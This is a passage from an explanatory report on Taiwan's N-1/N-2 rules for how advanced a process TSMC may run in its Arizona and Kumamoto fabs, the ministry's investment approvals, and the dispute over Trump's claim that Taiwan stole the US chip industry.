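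| A16 | Second half of 2026 (original plan) | By the end of the decade (planned) |
| A14 | 2028 (planned) | Planned, no date |

The 4nm process is a refinement of 5nm, so it belongs to the generation before 3nm. A16 keeps the basic transistor design of 2nm but moves the power wiring to the back of the wafer. It could count as a new generation because it has its own name and start date, or as a version of 2nm because the transistors are so similar. A16 had not reached mass production by 9 September 2026, when Focus Taiwan still described 2nm as the most advanced process in mass production.

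In the next table, "newest" means the newest process in volume production in Taiwan. The table is based on the assumptions that A16 is in production there by late 2027 and that Arizona does not start 2nm or A16 until Taiwan has started A14.

| Production in Arizona | Generations behind if A16 counts | Generations behind if A16 does not count |
|---|---|---|
| 4nm, now | 2 | 2 |
| 3nm, from late 2027 | 2 | 1 |
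| 2nm, after A14 starts in Taiwan | 2 | 1 |
| A16, after A14 starts in Taiwan | 1 | 1 |

All four comply with the N-1 rule. If A16 counts as a generation, only A16 fails the N-2 rule. If it does not, the second Arizona fab will violate the N-2 rule when it opens in 2027, and 2nm will violate it later.

The timing of production could cause trouble even under N-1. The third Arizona fab is due to receive equipment from September 2027. If it began making 2nm chips in 2028, a few months before A14 production started in Taiwan, it would be one generation behind only if A16 counted as a generation. Otherwise, it would be level with Taiwan.

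"Newest" could also mean the newest process in development. TSMC develops the next node while it produces the current one, so every gap in the table would grow by at least one generation and all four processes would pass N-2. This reading suits TSMC best, but the rule would protect Taiwan much less, because a process still in development supplies no chips and gives Taiwan little immediate leverage over TSMC's customers.

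N-1 and N-2 are therefore policies that a minister can reinterpret without changing the law. Arizona trails Taiwan by about two years for 4nm and nearly five for 3nm, and the gap for 2nm will probably be between two and a half and four years.

### The decisions on Kumamoto and Arizona

The clearest decision on a particular node concerns TSMC's second fab in Kumamoto, Japan. In June 2024 the MOEA approved a US$5.26 billion investment in the fab, which was to make chips at 6nm to 12nm. On 31 March 2026 it allowed TSMC to use 3nm there instead, according to Tseng and Shih's *Taiwan government approves TSMC's 3nm upgrade for second Japan fab* (2026). The ministry expects the fab to start operating in 2028, with a capacity of 15,000 wafers a month. An earthquake has since affected progress, as Kung acknowledged in 三立新聞網's *台積JASM二廠興建受大震影響* (2026).

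On the day of that approval, Taiwan's newest node in production was 2nm, so 3nm was only one generation behind, although Lin had described the rule as N-2 a few months earlier. The ministry could have reconciled its decision with N-2 by looking ahead to 2028, when TSMC expects to have A14 in production, or by counting processes in development. It may also not have applied N-2 at all.

TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, told Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, about the change of plan in February, the month before the ministry approved it. He attributed the change to demand for AI. To refuse, the ministry would have had to overrule a commitment that TSMC had already made to the leader of a friendly government.

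The Kumamoto case shows that the ministry reviews technology as well as money. It had approved the fab for older processes, and TSMC later asked for permission to upgrade it. If the ministry treats Arizona the same way, it will review each TSMC plan to move an existing fab there to a newer node.

The ministry's public decisions on Arizona reveal much less. On 2 July 2026 it approved a US$20 billion capital injection into TSMC's American subsidiary for a wafer fab and an advanced packaging plant. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC wins approval for US$20 billion investment in Arizona unit* (2026) mentions no node or conditions, and the ministry left further details to TSMC, so an outsider cannot tell from this whether officials applied N-1, N-2 or neither.

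The July 2026 approval was by far the largest of the ministry's Arizona approvals, all of which Newtalk's *台積電赴美投資核准達440億美元 經部：預期持續送件審查* (2026) lists. The ministry approved US$3.5 billion in December 2020, in two parts, and another US$3.5 billion in March 2023. It then approved US$4.5 billion in September 2023, US$5 billion in June 2024 and US$7.5 billion in September 2024. The July 2026 decision brought the total to US$44 billion.

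The US$44 billion approved since 2020 equals about 17 percent of the US$265 billion TSMC plans to invest in Arizona. Focus Taiwan's *Economics Ministry approves US$44B in TSMC U.S. investments since 2020* (2026) also suggests this comparison. Not all of the remaining 83 percent is awaiting approval, because the ministry reviews only the equity that TSMC puts into its subsidiary, not everything the subsidiary spends, as Newtalk also reported. The subsidiary could pay for some of its construction with loans, American subsidies or its own earnings. The ministry still expects more applications because the gap is so large.

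The ministry approved nothing for Arizona between September 2024 and July 2026, although TSMC announced an extra US$100 billion in March 2025. On 22 July 2026 Lu Yu-ling, a legislator from the opposition Kuomintang (KMT), asked Kung whether TSMC had filed applications for the two US$100 billion increases and whether the ministry had reviewed them, according to 三立新聞網's *台積電加碼赴美惹「掏空台灣」疑慮！龔明鑫掛「這1」保證* (2026). The system has a weakness here, because TSMC applies only after its board has approved a capital injection, which can be more than a year after the company has publicly promised the whole programme. The ministry then reviews the plan in instalments, when it has become much harder to refuse.

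### Whether the rule has held TSMC back

The ministry is not known to have refused any of TSMC's fabs in Arizona or Japan. The rule may still have an effect, because a company that knows the limits will avoid proposing projects that the ministry would refuse. TSMC might have moved 2nm production abroad sooner if Taiwan had no power to object.

But TSMC has good commercial reasons to start each new node in Taiwan anyway. Its research teams and most of its experienced engineers are there, and they need to be close by while a new process still has poor yields. Kuo's reversal also suggests that no firm rule was holding the company back. He said 2nm could not go abroad, TSMC kept its plan, and within about two months he changed his position. Later versions of the rule have also allowed that plan. On the present evidence, the policy has followed TSMC's schedule more than it has shaped it.

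Taiwan's decision on when to let TSMC take A14 to Arizona could show otherwise. TSMC's recent main generations have come about three years apart, with 3nm at the end of 2022, 2nm at the end of 2025 and A14 due in 2028. If that pace continues and the ministry counts only main generations in production, N-1 would keep A14 out of Arizona until about 2031, and N-2 until about 2034.

If the ministry instead counted each of the two improved versions due in 2029 as a generation, A14 would be two generations old within about a year of its launch, and N-2 would no longer keep it in Taiwan.

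## Washington's claims and demands, and the answers from Taiwan

President Trump says that Taiwan took the American chip industry and that he is bringing it back. He has repeated the accusation since the 2024 campaign and uses it to justify tariffs on chips and pressure on TSMC to build in Arizona. Taiwan's government rejects the accusation, but many Taiwanese think it has done so too timidly.

### How the accusation changed

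In a *Bloomberg Businessweek* interview published on 16 July 2024, Trump said, "Taiwan took our chip business from us." He called the Taiwanese "immensely wealthy" and said they should pay the United States for protection. Lee (2024) reported in *Taiwan says Trump 'might have some misunderstanding'* that the comments rattled Taiwan's officials and markets by suggesting that Trump saw the island's defence as a transaction.

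On Joe Rogan's podcast in late October, Trump said of the Taiwanese that "they stole our chip business", having earlier said "took". He complained that they paid nothing for protection, whereas the mob makes people pay. He also threatened tariffs on Taiwanese chips, according to Taiwan News. TSMC's American-traded shares fell 4.3 percent the following Monday. FTV News' *Premier, economics minister disagree that Taiwan 'stole' US chip business* (2024) linked the fall to his remark, though a single day's trading is weak evidence of a cause.

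After Trump returned to office, tariffs became the main issue. In February 2025 he signed a memorandum preparing new tariffs and said Taiwan had taken the chip business away, adding, "we want that business back", the Taipei Times reported. During his visit to Beijing in May 2026, he told Fox News, "They stole our chip industry," and blamed earlier presidents for not imposing tariffs of up to 200 percent on Taiwanese chips, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan rejects Trump's claim it 'stole' U.S. chip industry* (2026).

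On 18 June he made the same argument on his social network, Truth Social, writing that "Stupid Presidents" had let "Taiwan and others steal our Semiconductor Factories" because they forgot to protect American industry with tariffs. Washington Examiner's *Trump blames previous 'stupid presidents' for Taiwan stealing 'our semiconductor factories'* (2026) reported that he used the post to defend the US government's purchase of a 9.9 percent stake in Intel.

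Trump returned to the subject before the midterm elections in November. At a Republican gathering on 9 September, he said Taiwan would have to pay a tariff of 100 percent, 200 percent, 50 percent or "whatever" to sell chips in America, according to the Taiwanese news site ETtoday. On 25 October, he told Fox News that Taiwan had stolen "100 percent" of the business by making chips at ridiculous prices and pouring them into the United States, the Chinese-language broadcaster ETTV America reported.

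Trump still sometimes says "took", so his language has not hardened steadily. His demands have changed more. In 2024 he mostly argued that Taiwan owed America money for its defence, but he now argues that it owes America factories.

### What Taiwan bought, and what American firms gave up

Taiwan's chip industry did begin with American technology, which Taiwan paid for. In 1976 the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI), a government-backed laboratory, signed a US$3.5 million agreement with the Radio Corporation of America (RCA). RCA transferred a process for making CMOS chips, still the industry's dominant type, and trained Taiwanese engineers to use it.

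The journalist Tim Culpan retells this history in Culpium's *Dear President Trump, We Didn't Steal Your Chip Business*, a satirical letter written as if by Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te. Culpan puts Taiwan's gross national product that year at US$1,143 per person, so the fee equalled the annual output of about 3,000 people.

Morris Chang, TSMC's founder, was an American citizen who had spent 25 years at Texas Instruments. According to Culpan, he suggested in 1976 that the company make chips for outside customers, but his superiors turned him down. He left in 1983, worked briefly at another American firm and moved to Taiwan in 1985 to run ITRI. When he founded TSMC two years later, Intel and Texas Instruments, two of America's leading chipmakers, turned down his offer to invest in the business that Trump says Taiwan stole.

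Other American companies later became TSMC's customers because they didn't want to run fabs. J.W. Kuo, the former economy minister, argued in the Taipei Times in 2026 that American firms chose to leave manufacturing to Asia and concentrate on research, design and brands. He called this "a strategic decision based on comparative advantage" rather than a forced retreat.

Nvidia fits his description well. It designed chips and needed someone to make them, so its founder, Jensen Huang, wrote to TSMC in 1997. Chang called him in reply.

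AMD made its own chips for decades, but it couldn't afford to keep up and sold its factories to investors from the United Arab Emirates. It promised to keep buying its best chips from them, then paid for permission to go elsewhere when their technology disappointed. After the exclusive arrangement ended in 2019, it turned to TSMC, and Culpan writes that AMD's revenue doubled within two years.

Kuo, who founded a company that supplies chipmakers, makes the division of labour sound more harmonious than it was. America gave up part of the industry willingly, but Intel lost its lead in manufacturing in the late 2010s, when long delays to its 10nm process allowed TSMC to overtake it.

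### Where Trump has a point

The US share of world wafer fabrication fell by about 27 percentage points between 1990 and 2024. Taiwan has only about 21 percent of the world's capacity, so even if it had taken all of that from America, other countries would have to account for the rest of the fall. A country's share can also shrink while its output grows, if other countries expand faster.

The complaint is stronger for the most advanced processors, which the United States had no capacity to make in 2022, according to an estimate by the American industry. The security risk is real regardless of who is to blame for it.

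Taiwan's government also helped its chipmakers a great deal. It ran the laboratory that bought RCA's process and put up nearly half of TSMC's starting capital. Taiwanese writers on the industry openly acknowledge this help. In Focus Taiwan's *Trump wrong to have Taiwan chip on his shoulder* (2025), Elizabeth Sun, a former TSMC deputy spokesperson, praised the technology writer Owen Lin for crediting government support as well as Chang's leadership and the staff's work.

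This support put American manufacturers, whose private investors were less patient than Taiwan's government, at a disadvantage. An American worker who lost a factory job might reasonably call that unfair competition. But it wasn't theft, and Washington has since adopted the same method through the CHIPS Act and its stake in Intel.

Trump's newer complaint about ridiculous prices is hard to reconcile with TSMC's large profits. American companies designed and ordered the chips, so Taiwan did not push them onto the American market.

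Tariffs of 200 percent probably would not have kept the industry in America. TSMC's American customers would have been among the companies paying them. Many of those customers' chips went into phones and computers assembled elsewhere in Asia, so a tariff on imported chips would not have applied to them. Tariffs also could not have fixed the problems with Intel's 10nm process.

### Taiwan's official replies

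In September 2024 Kuo, then economy minister, told reporters that Trump "might have some misunderstanding". He said American companies commissioned the chips and still earned the highest margins. Premier Cho Jung-tai was even more cautious after the Rogan interview. When reporters asked about it, he spoke of the support for Taiwan in both American parties. He said "Of course, I disagree" only after Wang Hung-wei, a legislator from the opposition KMT, asked him directly in the legislature.

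Chen Po-chih, a senior adviser to President Lai, told Taiwan's Central News Agency (CNA) in February 2025 that the earliest technology and training had come from the United States, which had wanted Taiwan to succeed. He said Taiwanese contract manufacturing then helped American computer companies recover from Japanese competition, and that "the US has won, thanks to Taiwan."

The cabinet made its most direct public denial in May 2026, a week after the Fox News interview in Beijing. Its spokesperson, Michelle Lee, said Taiwan could not have become so competitive by "illegitimate means", and that Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun had explained the industry's history to American negotiators. The cabinet's secretary-general, Xavier Chang, told the legislature that Taiwan "did not steal chips from the world" but supplies them to it.

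Lee also called the industry the result of "independent development by local companies", and Cho had similarly said in 2024 that Taiwan developed it independently. Both accounts leave out RCA and the government's role. Chen and Xavier Chang both acknowledge the American technology, which makes their accounts more accurate. It also makes them more persuasive, because a paid licence is the best evidence against a charge of theft.

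President Lai tried a gentler approach. At a celebration of 250 years of American independence on 27 May, he gave the American Institute in Taiwan a copy of Morris Chang's autobiography to pass on to Trump. He later told a Taiwanese broadcaster that he hoped the book would help Trump understand the island's semiconductor industry, according to 三立新聞網. Trump repeated the accusation within a month.

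### Critics who wanted a stronger answer

The day before the cabinet's May denial, Robert Tsao, the founder of United Microelectronics Corp. (UMC), another large Taiwanese contract chipmaker, had urged the government to speak up. He called Trump's accusation a diplomatically hostile gesture and said Trump was using it to justify forcing Taiwanese companies to build in America. He wanted the cabinet, ITRI and TSMC to hold a joint press conference on where the technology came from and how much Taiwan had invested in it. Tsao is a fierce critic of Beijing and has campaigned against KMT legislators, so his complaint was not just partisan opposition to the government.

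The opposition parties have made the same complaint. Huang Kuo-chang, chairman of the Taiwan People's Party (TPP), the smaller of the two main opposition parties, said on 4 July that Taiwan's chips came from engineers who worked themselves to exhaustion and from generations of public support. He said the government had a duty to protect the industry, even from an ally, CNA reported.

In September, a deputy minister at the National Science and Technology Council was asked about Trump's latest tariff threat and said that Trump often said things and "we just listen". He corrected himself almost at once, adding that Taiwan took its relationship with Washington seriously. 三立新聞網 reported criticism from both the KMT and the governing Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), whose legislators asked officials to be more careful.

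On 28 October, Hung Mong-kai, a KMT legislator, asked the foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, why his ministry had not formally replied to Trump's latest accusation. Lin reportedly answered that, on a careful reading, Trump was "a bit frustrated or a bit envious" that the industry had grown up in Taiwan instead of America. Hung accused him of making Washington's behaviour look better than it was. Huanqiu, a Chinese state-owned news site, reported the exchange, citing Taiwan's *United Daily News*. Its version needs some caution because it chose a remark that embarrassed Taipei.

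A commentary on China Taiwan Net, another Chinese site, added that a TPP caucus leader had demanded a formal protest. It also quoted the KMT legislator Niu Hsu-ting, who feared that Trump's words would spread "like a virus" once Taiwan's chips became easier to replace. Wang Hung-wei worried in 2024 that the idea would catch on around the world if Trump won. Neither offered evidence that foreigners believed it, but an unanswered accusation could make it easier for an American president to demand more.

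Taiwan's government has an obvious reason for restraint, since it needs American weapons and was trying to protect its tariff terms. In May 2026 Trump said he was holding arms sales to Taiwan "in abeyance" and called them "a very good negotiating chip", according to Fortune's *Trump thinks Taiwan is a 'very good negotiating chip' with China* (2026). A formal protest could have put the arms sales and the tariff terms at risk and probably wouldn't have changed Trump's mind.

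Tsao's press conference would have been much less risky because it would have set out facts without attacking the president. Taiwan's government has moved some way towards this by addressing Americans other than Trump. In a November article for the American journal *Foreign Affairs*, Lin presented Taiwan as a partner the United States needs to achieve its AI ambitions, as 三立新聞網's *投書權威期刊《外交事務》 林佳龍：美國的AI壯志需要台灣協力促成* reported.

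### The demand for half

In September 2025, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told NewsNation that he had proposed a "50-50" split to Taiwan, in which the United States would make half of the chips it needs. He asked how America would get the chips it required to protect Taiwan if Taiwan made 95 percent of them. This reversed the silicon shield argument by treating American dependence on Taiwan's chips as an obstacle to defending the island.

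Ars Technica's *Taiwan rejects Trump's demand to shift 50% of chip manufacturing into US* (2025) described the proposal as moving half of Taiwan's chip supply chain to America in exchange for "some kind of security guarantee". That would be a much larger demand than meeting half of American needs, which Taiwan could do from new fabs in Arizona while also expanding at home. Moving half of its supply chain would shrink the industry in Taiwan.

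Cheng refused on 1 October, after returning from trade talks. She said Taiwan had made no such commitment, that the subject had not come up in that round and that "we will not agree to such a condition". The KMT agreed with her. Eric Chu, then its chairman, said no one could sell out Taiwan or TSMC.

Owen Lin said later that month that making half of America's chips locally would be "difficult within 10 years" because of differences in talent and working culture. Chen, the presidential adviser, had already argued that TSMC would be less competitive if it moved entirely to the United States, and that China would benefit. He warned that if Washington suppressed Taiwan's industry, some of its engineers might join Chinese companies.

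Growing American demand makes half even harder to reach. In July 2026, Shen Jung-chin, an associate professor at York University in Canada, used trade data to argue that American AI was becoming more dependent on imports from Taiwan, according to 三立新聞網's *川普嗆奪100%晶片生意！學者酸「又吹牛」 貼數據打臉：越來越依賴台灣* (2026).

Despite Cheng's refusal, Lutnick said on the day of the January 2026 trade deal that the aim was to bring 40 percent of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States. He threatened 100 percent tariffs on companies that didn't build there. In a television interview in February, Cheng said she had told Washington this was impossible because Taiwan had built its network of suppliers over decades and could not just move it. The deal commits Taiwanese companies to spend money in the United States but does not require a set share of production there, so Taiwan avoided the requirement Cheng most opposed.

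### How Taiwan received the factories and the deal

Taiwanese worries about TSMC's investment in Arizona began before Trump's second term. When the company expanded its plans there in 2022, critics feared "de-Taiwanisation", in which its engineers and best technology would gradually leave Taiwan. The government denied that this was happening.

Morris Chang, by then retired, said in April 2022 that America's attempt to rebuild its chip manufacturing would be an expensive exercise in futility, because the country had too few skilled workers and its costs were too high. That December, at a ceremony for the Arizona fab attended by President Biden, he said that globalisation and free trade were almost dead.

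The reaction was sharper in March 2025, when TSMC announced its first extra US$100 billion investment beside Trump at the White House. Ma Ying-jeou, a former KMT president, accused the government of handing over TSMC as a protection fee. Three days after the announcement, President Lai appeared with TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, and said that Washington had not pressured the company. Wei said he was responding to customers. But Trump told Congress that TSMC had come to avoid tariffs, which casts doubt on Lai's statement.

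Two weeks later, Trump described the total as US$200 billion, US$35 billion more than TSMC had promised. TSMC referred people to its original announcement. *Trump Makes Another Bid* (2025), a column in the *United Daily News*, which is generally sympathetic to the KMT, asked whether the silicon shield had turned into a cash machine.

Some business leaders were more relaxed. Before Trump's second inauguration, Ho Chun-sheng, a co-founder of the industrial computer maker Advantech, rejected the popular joke that TSMC was becoming an American company. In a Taiwan FactCheck Center interview, *川普2.0來襲!何春盛:企業勇敢走出去,讓台灣繼續在全球扮演關鍵角色*, he noted that 90 percent of TSMC's fabs were in Taiwan and that foreigners already owned more than 70 percent of its shares.

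Ho's first figure is reassuring, at least for now, but the second is less so because foreign shareholders have no particular reason to keep production in Taiwan if it becomes more profitable elsewhere.

The cabinet presented the January 2026 deal as a success because it gave Taiwan the same tariff rate as Japan and South Korea, along with protection from future chip tariffs. The deal renewed critics' fear of "hollowing out", in which Taiwan's factories, suppliers and skilled jobs follow TSMC abroad. The KMT raised that fear with the economy minister again in July, after TSMC added another US$100 billion to its US investment.

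Beijing makes a similar criticism for its own purposes. Chen Binhua, a spokesman for China's Taiwan Affairs Office, said on 28 October that the DPP was selling out Taiwan's best industries to win American support for independence. China Taiwan Net's commentary concluded that the island's chipmakers would be safer if they integrated with the mainland economy. The KMT and TPP legislators who want a firmer reply to Trump are instead asking for better protection of a Taiwanese industry.

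The quarrel also affects whether the legislature will ratify the trade deal. The KMT and the TPP together hold a majority, so the cabinet will need votes from at least one of them.
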